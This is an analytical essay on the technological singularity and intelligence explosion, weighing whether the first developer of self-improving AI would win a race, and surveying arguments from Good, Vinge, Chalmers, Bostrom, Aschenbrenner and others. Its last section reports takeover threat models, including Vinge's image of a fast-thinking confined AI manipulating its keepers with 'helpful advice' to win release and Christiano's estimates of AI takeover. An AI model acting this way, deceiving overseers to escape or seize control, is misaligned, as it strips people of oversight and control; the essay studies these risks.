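# The singularity and the intelligence explosion as a finishing line for AI

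## What the singularity and the intelligence explosion are, and what would make them a finishing line

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment at which humans can no longer predict or control the change driven by artificial intelligence (AI). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less, and many writers expect it to lead to the singularity. Both ideas took shape between the 1950s and the 1990s. For most of their history, only futurists and science-fiction writers gave them much thought, but in 2026 AI companies plan around them. People inside and outside those companies often talk as if the explosion were a finishing line, a point that somebody will reach first and that will settle the competition to build AI. Whether it could be one depends on how the terms are defined, and writers have defined them in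 several ways.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

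Good's definition does not guarantee the explosion that he thought would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that beats people at designing machines can probably improve on a machine that people designed, but the definition does not specify how large the improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, the successor manages a further 5 percent, the next one 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines keep improving, but the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. If every generation manages 10 percent instead, ability doubles roughly every seven generations. Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

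Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but that hardly weakens his argument, which doesn't depend on a date.

### How the word "singularity" came in

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long obituary of the mathematician, recalls a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence, which comes just after a worry of von Neumann's that people might stop valuing abstract science, and it does not mention thinking machines.

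Von Neumann had thought about machines that build machines, though. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his work on automata from the late 1940s. He held that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only make something simpler than itself, while one above that level can make something equally or more complex, and the process "can become explosive". Ulam's sentence does not connect this idea to the singularity.

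Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word to Good's machine in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an article for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He quoted both Ulam and Good and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of intelligence greater than human. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded", a claim about the limits of foresight. He listed four routes to it, so it could in principle arrive without AI: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a possible future without it, in which engineers could not automate the design of ever more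 complex hardware, computing power levelled off, and people lived through a golden age that was also the end of progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word "singularity" for something gentler. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined it as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed this to exponential growth in information technology generally. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of its opening years. In his account, people keep up by merging with their machines.

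Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still dated the singularity to around 2045 but now called it an "event", the merger itself, in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud. He stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor and that he does not expect rates of change to become infinite. His singularity therefore differs from a mathematical one, which is a date at which some quantity in a model does go to infinity.

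### Three claims under one word

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a bolder strong claim. One of the strong claims involves superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

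| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond it is unpredictable | Vinge |
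| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That would mean predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. The forecaster would also be assuming that progress continues at its old pace, but an intelligence explosion would speed it up.

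Even the core claims can be true or false independently of one another. Technology could go on accelerating for a century with people doing all the research. A medical treatment could produce a generation of people far cleverer than anyone alive today, and they could make the future very strange without finding a way to repeat the gain. An intelligence explosion could begin and then reach a limit that engineers had foreseen, such as the supply of electricity. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a chart of falling computing costs is evidence about acceleration, but it doesn't show whether an AI system can design a better one.

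### Mechanism, process and result

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building their own successors. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the mechanism that drives an intelligence explosion, with a singularity as the supposed end state. This causal order is useful, but neither step guarantees the next. AI systems might improve their successors for years with shrinking gains and never set off an explosion. An explosion might also stay within what people can foresee and steer, in which case it would not lead to a singularity in Vinge's sense.

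Authors disagree about what each term covers. On the singularity, for example, Vinge expected machines to leave people behind, while Kurzweil expects people to advance with them.

In 2007, Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction going critical. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* sorts explosions by the feedback loops they need. In a software explosion, better AI software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to improve chip design. A full-stack explosion needs AI to improve chip production too, and that loop is the slowest because it has to wait for new factories. "Intelligence explosion" can therefore refer to something that happens inside existing data centres or something that depends on years of construction.

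Recursive self-improvement is the most disputed of the three. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, found everyone agreeing that the term refers to feedback in which AI's abilities affect how AI improves. Some people apply it to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only when the whole process runs without people. The researchers stopped using it as a technical term. Instead, they ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up even when the supply of researchers and computing power stays fixed.

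Whether the event has already happened depends on these choices. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that contributes to speeding up AI research. That is already under way, since Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged that month. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of that figure, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead consider the strength of the feedback. They estimate that it is currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

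The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is ambiguous. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, an online forum post, contrasts an "easy" version, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, with a "hard" version, in which an AI redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. Nearly all the current argument about companies concerns the easy version.

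Specialists also have difficulty defining recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group at an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members soon realised that they first had to agree on what the term meant, including whether it applied if people still supplied the hardware or approved each step. Conitzer, a computer scientist, suspected a deeper disagreement about what the process would produce. Some members seemed to imagine a much more powerful version of today's AI, confined mostly to computers. Others seemed to imagine AI that runs factories and sends out space probes for reasons people could still understand, or AI whose way of thinking no human could grasp. The process might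 also fizzle out.

Written usage is no more consistent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that the field's vocabulary "conflates fundamentally different ambitions". Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, charted the terms authors have introduced since Good and found that most never appear in anyone else's work. "Intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" are among the few that spread, which may be part of why they now have so many meanings.

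### Three conditions for a finishing line

None of these definitions includes a winner. Good's argument is about machines and "man", with no rival firms or countries. Kurzweil describes a merger that people in general take part in. Vinge did expect competition, and he thought that a ban on such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. But he did not think the builder would win, because such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The idea of a finishing line adds a winner to all three accounts, so it needs its own test. Here, a finishing line is a threshold that meets three conditions, which none of the three writers proposes as a set.

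- People can locate it in time. Observers can agree, at least roughly and soon afterwards, on when somebody crossed it.
- Crossing it ends the contest. Nothing that the others do later changes the outcome.
- The first to cross gains a lasting prize, one that latecomers cannot take away or match by arriving later.

A 100-metre sprint meets all three conditions. Officials paint the line on the track, and a camera records who reached it first. The runner in second place can't change the result by running harder afterwards, and the winner keeps the medal.

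Industrialisation meets none of these conditions. Historians still argue over when in the eighteenth century it began in Britain, and nobody living at the time could have named the day. Industrialising first gave Britain a large advantage, but the advantage faded and other countries kept competing. By 1900 the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain. Industrialisation still changed human life profoundly, so a development can matter enormously without meeting these conditions.

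A contest can also meet some of these conditions and not others. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on an undisputed date, 4 October 1957, but the United States still put the first people on the Moon. An AI company might likewise announce on a particular day that one of its models had trained a successor without human help, and a rival might do the same a few months later. A lead might also become permanent through many small gains, without anyone being able to say on which day it did. And even if crossing the line ended the contest, the builder would win no prize if the machine failed Good's proviso that it be docile.

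People have to make decisions now, in December 2026, that depend on these distinctions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in May that he saw a better than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. The METR researchers think an acceleration could still fizzle out, but they cannot rule out a long and rapid one. Conitzer reports that some people at the October event compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started the process, but each developer would rather start it than leave it to someone else. Others there rejected the comparison. Much depends on what a developer would lose by coming second. If the threshold is a finishing line, a developer that stops for six months of safety testing could lose everything to a rival, whereas if it is more like industrialisation, the same pause would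 set the developer back by something closer to six months.

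## The view that the first to build self-improving AI wins

People who see self-improving AI as a finishing line expect its first developer to gain power that nobody can later take away. They argue that AI that can improve AI will go on to reach superintelligence, and that a small lead at the start of this process will become unbeatable by the end. Different writers developed these two claims, and a person can accept either without the other.

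### Chalmers's argument that superintelligence will follow

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's short passage into an argument with separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the cleverest person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows, with every step subject to the proviso "absent defeaters":

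1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Both arguments assume that the brain works by processes engineers can reproduce. The machine need not be conscious, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

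To get from AI to AI+, developers need to build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. All of today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so this step now looks easier to accept than it did in 2010. To reject it, someone would have to hold that intelligence, or people's ability to create it, reaches its limit at about the human level.

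The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's own reasoning, and it assumes much more. Its crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that holds, each system can build a successor that is better by at least the same factor, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. Chalmers thought opponents would do best to attack this thesis, as the philosopher David Thorstad has since done. Chalmers himself illustrated how it might fail with a series of gains that shrinks from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5.

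He still found the thesis plausible, because small differences between designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. But the example has the same gap as Good's argument, since the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the designers' ability.

The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, or even for intelligence in general. Chalmers reformulates the argument for any ability that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability, such as programming. If superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase and each generation is 10 percent better than the last, 49 generations are enough. That would take about four years at one month per generation, or about half a century at one year per generation. A surge in programming ability would matter much less if abilities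 such as doing science or waging war did not rise with it. Chalmers considered it an open question how closely these abilities would be connected.

Chalmers's argument requires very little speed. He expects AI+ to run on hardware much faster than the brain, which should shorten each generation, but he uses "soon after" to mean "within decades" and "before long" to mean "within centuries". All his premises could therefore be true even if latecomers had decades to catch up.

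A defeater, in his sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or an energy shortage would count, as would a decision by people or the AI+ systems not to build the next generation. Diminishing returns do not count, because in that case the systems lack the capacity. Without this restriction, the argument would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

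Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation, or active prevention, was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans), since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Shulman (2011), of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), similarly argued that people might choose to slow AI down for safety, but that states have a reason to race because a lead in AI could bring overwhelming military advantage. Belief in a finishing line therefore weakens the restraint that would be most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

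### From a small lead to a decisive one

Chalmers's premises do not imply that the first developer wins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) added that step in *Superintelligence* with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A project with this advantage could disable its competitors and form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

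Whether any project gets so far ahead depends largely on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. To see how large a lead is normal, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers competed over in the twentieth century. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The gap was about four months for satellites, four for intercontinental missiles and one for human spaceflight. If AI projects are similarly spaced, a takeoff lasting days or weeks will almost certainly be over before the second project begins its own. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. With a takeoff of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

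The same lead in time also gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If the ability of their systems doubles every year, the leader's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is always 64 times as capable.

Bostrom thought a speed-up of this kind was likely. In his model, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point he calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. In one of his illustrations, a system has been doubling in capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months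 the system is a thousand times as capable. The illustration assumes that the system keeps getting easier to improve. If the difficulty stayed constant and the system did all the work itself, growth would be only exponential.

On this reasoning, even a takeoff that lasts a year could produce a winner. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the rival is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. Kokotajlo (2019) extended the claim to slower takeoffs in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

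Bostrom accepted that copying the leader usually helps followers catch up, but he compared them to racing cyclists, who lose the shelter of the riders in front if they drop too far back. A developer that is far enough behind may not understand the leader's advances, or may lack the technology to use them. An AI system also has no disgruntled employees who could take what they know to a competitor.

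Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a guest contribution to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the book. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a developer with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase, so the growth of AI budgets since 2014 has reduced the productivity gain required. Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. He disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how likely such a jump is.

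A long lead also gives a developer time to be cautious. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that building a way to control an AI might take another six months after the rest of the system is finished, and that a developer in a tight race might be unable to pause that long without losing its lead.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a national race

Bostrom wrote about projects, regardless of who ran them. A decade later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to countries. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China.

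Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrated the effect of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he put the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the same 20 to 30 years. He thought such a lead would probably overcome even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could locate submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's weapons. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thought, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

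The comparison with the Gulf War leaves out preparation time. The coalition had years to manufacture its equipment and train people to use it, whereas a country two years ahead in AI would have to design, test and build its new weapons within those two years. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that frictions could slow this down, and his answers were robot factories and superhuman hacking. Robot factories would also take time to build, but hacking might shut down an opponent's forces without any new factories, so the hacking argument matters more if the lead is only months.

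Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms or finished models. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful" because each side would gain too much by breaking it. In his view, the best hope was for an alliance of democracies to move quickly, get well ahead, and then use part of its lead to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion, but with a two-month lead it would have "no margin at all".

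Aschenbrenner's best-known forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that broadly matches human intellectual ability, would arrive in 2027, so it is still open. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May 2026, and eight others that had failed. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that electric power, rather than chips, would limit the construction of American data centres, and that AI would soon master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. By Dubach's reckoning, the latter took about 18 months. The failures included many of his political predictions: AI labs did not merge voluntarily, Congress did not spend trillions, the democracies did not form a coalition, and the United States did not keep tightening its export controls.

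*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) finds one clear error among eight major predictions, the forecast that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. This matters for the national race because a country cannot easily build a two-year lead if its rivals can download a model only months behind the best. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so these results do not test the claim that it would be decisive in war.

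### Patel's argument from mathematics

The first half of the case, that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence, gained a prominent supporter in November 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. Soon after that, he expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027.

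Measurements at AI companies, where AI already speeds up research, were part of the reason, but AI's progress in mathematics was "a really important update". Patel recalls that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 models could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026 an AI had solved one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

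The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is automating proof, with very little sign so far that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that progress has been uneven but argues that this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept is often more valuable to them than many settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or produces a smarter model, and they can find out by trying it. A researcher can therefore make a lot of progress through persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was already known, and an AI researcher he spoke to thinks people could have combined the pieces two years earlier.

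The two kinds of research differ, though, in how hard it is to check an answer. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the only sure test is an expensive training run.

Patel answered his critics eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress he described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. But GPT-6, which he also considers narrow, is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. He argued that if AI that is good only at AI research made that much progress in a single year, the resulting models would have much more general abilities.

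Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system cannot cheat on, and then finding the data to train it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He had also helped fund a study comparing public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, but that most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI that can replace them could do it too.

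This is a good answer on the data used in the first stage of training, which is what the study covered. It is less convincing on cheating. Text prediction is hard to fake but doesn't directly measure whether a model can run a laboratory or a company. Developers can train for a video-game test as they can for any other.

Patel argues about how soon the explosion will come, and does not claim that the first developer wins. In a debate he hosted later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50 percent, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20 percent. By Patel's account, both concluded that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. Aschenbrenner started from similar expectations but reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

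### What would have to be true

The view also requires an identifiable point at which self-improvement begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants that recursive self-improvement will not begin at an exact moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and progress speeding up in a way that observers expect to last. That would be precise enough for a finishing line if rival developers and governments could agree on when it had happened.

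The first developer of self-improving AI would gain a lasting advantage only if all of the following conditions held. Several depend on the speed of takeoff, since a faster takeoff leaves rivals less time to copy the leader and governments less time to react.

1. AI becomes able to do the whole job of AI research, including the parts where results are slow or expensive to check.
2. Each gain in ability leads to a further gain at least as large in proportion, for enough generations to reach superintelligence.
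3. Those generations pass quickly compared with the gap between the leader and its nearest rival.
4. No disaster, shortage, law or change of heart stops the process.
5. Observers can tell, at least roughly and soon afterwards, when a developer has crossed the threshold.
6. Rivals cannot copy, steal or rediscover the leader's methods in time.
7. The leader can turn better AI into economic and military power before others respond, even when those others have nuclear weapons.
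8. The leader uses that power to prevent anyone from catching up later.
9. The AI stays under its builder's control throughout, so that the builder is the one who wins.

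## The view that human foresight and control end there

Some people expect the same intelligence explosion as Bostrom and Aschenbrenner but do not think any developer would win the race to it. They expect the AI to stop serving its builder during the explosion, so the first developer to get there would be the first to lose control. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) accepts that companies and countries are racing, and that AI able to do AI research as well as people would be a critical threshold. But he thinks such AI would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it", so the race can have only one winner, "AI itself". Katja Grace has questioned on similar grounds whether racing is worthwhile.

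Vinge gave the best-known version of this view in 1993. He wrote that people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them by letting animals live or die. Machines that ran such tests even faster, he argued, would throw out all the old rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible, and he had "only analogies" for what might happen a month or two later. Science-fiction writers had already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they extrapolated carefully.

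Vinge's wall combines three claims:

- **Unpredictable:** nobody can forecast in detail what a superintelligence will do.
- **Incomprehensible:** nobody can understand what it has done, even afterwards.
- **Uncontrollable:** nobody can influence what it does.

Prediction, understanding and control do not always go together. Astronomers can predict and explain an eclipse but cannot stop it. A company director may be unable to predict or follow the work of the firm's mathematicians but can still close their department. Aguirre asks how people could control something they "can neither understand nor predict", implying that they could not, but that does not automatically follow.

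### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Anyone who could always predict a chess program's next move could play at least as well as the program by making the predicted moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses this to show that a more intelligent opponent must be unpredictable in detail. Vinge is right on that point almost by definition.

People may still be able to predict an outcome when they cannot predict the moves that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and would guess the same move for both in any position. He can still predict that Kasparov will win, and a draw or a loss would count against that prediction. Surprising moves alone would not justify it, since a player who moves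 at random is also hard to predict and will almost certainly lose.

In another of the essay's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving at the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different neighbourhood. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans competently and knows the roads.

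Both predictions depend on knowing the goal. If nobody knows what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, the same reasoning implies only that it will probably succeed. Yudkowsky's reply to Vinge therefore works well only if developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals they intend.

The setting matters too. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, because the game has so few possibilities. But Yudkowsky points out that every computer is part of a much more complicated world. A program that got onto the internet could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

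Some forecasts don't require knowing the AI's goals or what it will discover. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect an intelligence explosion to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. They also acknowledge that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would have missed many of the main developments. Vinge himself thought that, after the singularity, superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves until the idea of a single self broke down.

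### Work that people could not follow

Yudkowsky illustrates the claim that AI's work would be incomprehensible with a more helpful example than chess. People in the eleventh century would have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces. They would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know the facts it relies on. A superintelligence might likewise win with strategies that people would not understand even if they saw them in advance.

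But people who can't predict something may still come to understand it. Anyone standing in front of a working air conditioner would feel the cold air, and a patient teacher could eventually explain how it works.

Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly" superhuman. He was more concerned with a "strongly" superhuman mind, which would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. If superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, no teacher could help people understand its insights.

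Nobody knows whether such a gap exists above the human level. One reason to doubt it is that people, unlike dogs, can write things down and work through an idea in small steps when it is too large to hold in mind at once. But this takes time, and an explosion would leave little of it, so people could lose track of events they were capable of understanding. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if technology advanced ten times faster while people did not speed up, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

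### The point of no return

Speed is also central to Vinge's case that people would lose control. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have the equivalent of a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed for the keepers. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of thinking, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to release. Developers could instead build rules into the machine, but he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and that competition would favour machines without them.

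The machine's keepers could refuse all its advice, but then they would have no reason to keep it. The argument is strongest when several developers each fear that a rival will take advice from its own machine. Loss of control is then partly a result of the race, and an agreement among the developers could reduce the danger.

Vinge thought people could have influence before the event but would lose it later. He wrote that small things set off avalanches and that people are free to choose the initial conditions, even if they can't be sure which nudge is the right one.

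Humans lose control at the point of no return, which Mowshowitz defines as the time after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change how things play out. He distinguishes it from other dates people have in mind when they discuss how long is left: when an AI system gains a particular ability, when AI changes the physical world, when AI takes over AI research, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. The point of no return could come well before a visible takeover, just as a loaded oil tanker can be too close to rocks to stop while they are still kilometres away.

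Mowshowitz thinks the loss of control, like the start of recursive self-improvement, will probably have no exact moment. The ability to change course will probably fade gradually, without anyone facing a single yes-or-no decision. Thinking of the loss as a single point is still useful, because precautions have to be in place before it happens.

The point of no return has two defects as a finishing line. First, observers might never agree on when it was crossed, because that depends on what people could still have achieved if they had acted differently. It also depends on how quickly they can act, so a government that needs a year to respond will pass it sooner than one that needs a week. Second, crossing it would end the contest between developers without any of them winning.

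Mowshowitz thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass this point during 2027. He rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent warning of this kind. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2014 he doubted Bostrom's sudden jump in capability, and he had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe. But by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

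In November he gave three lectures in Toronto, and began the first with what he called his most important sentence: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hoped the true figure was lower because governments might intervene.

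Christiano also gave shorter-term figures, speaking as a private citizen, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from the following week. He thought the risk of takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. Without a slowdown, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within that year. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his estimates imply that the chance of takeover would be well above 30 percent if superintelligence arrived within the year.

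The numbers partly reflect his main short-term worry, which is that AI will increasingly automate its own development, rapidly raising both the amount and the quality of the work that goes into it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He thinks developers would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point in a rapid explosion, and that their risk assessments might not show them in time that something was going wrong.

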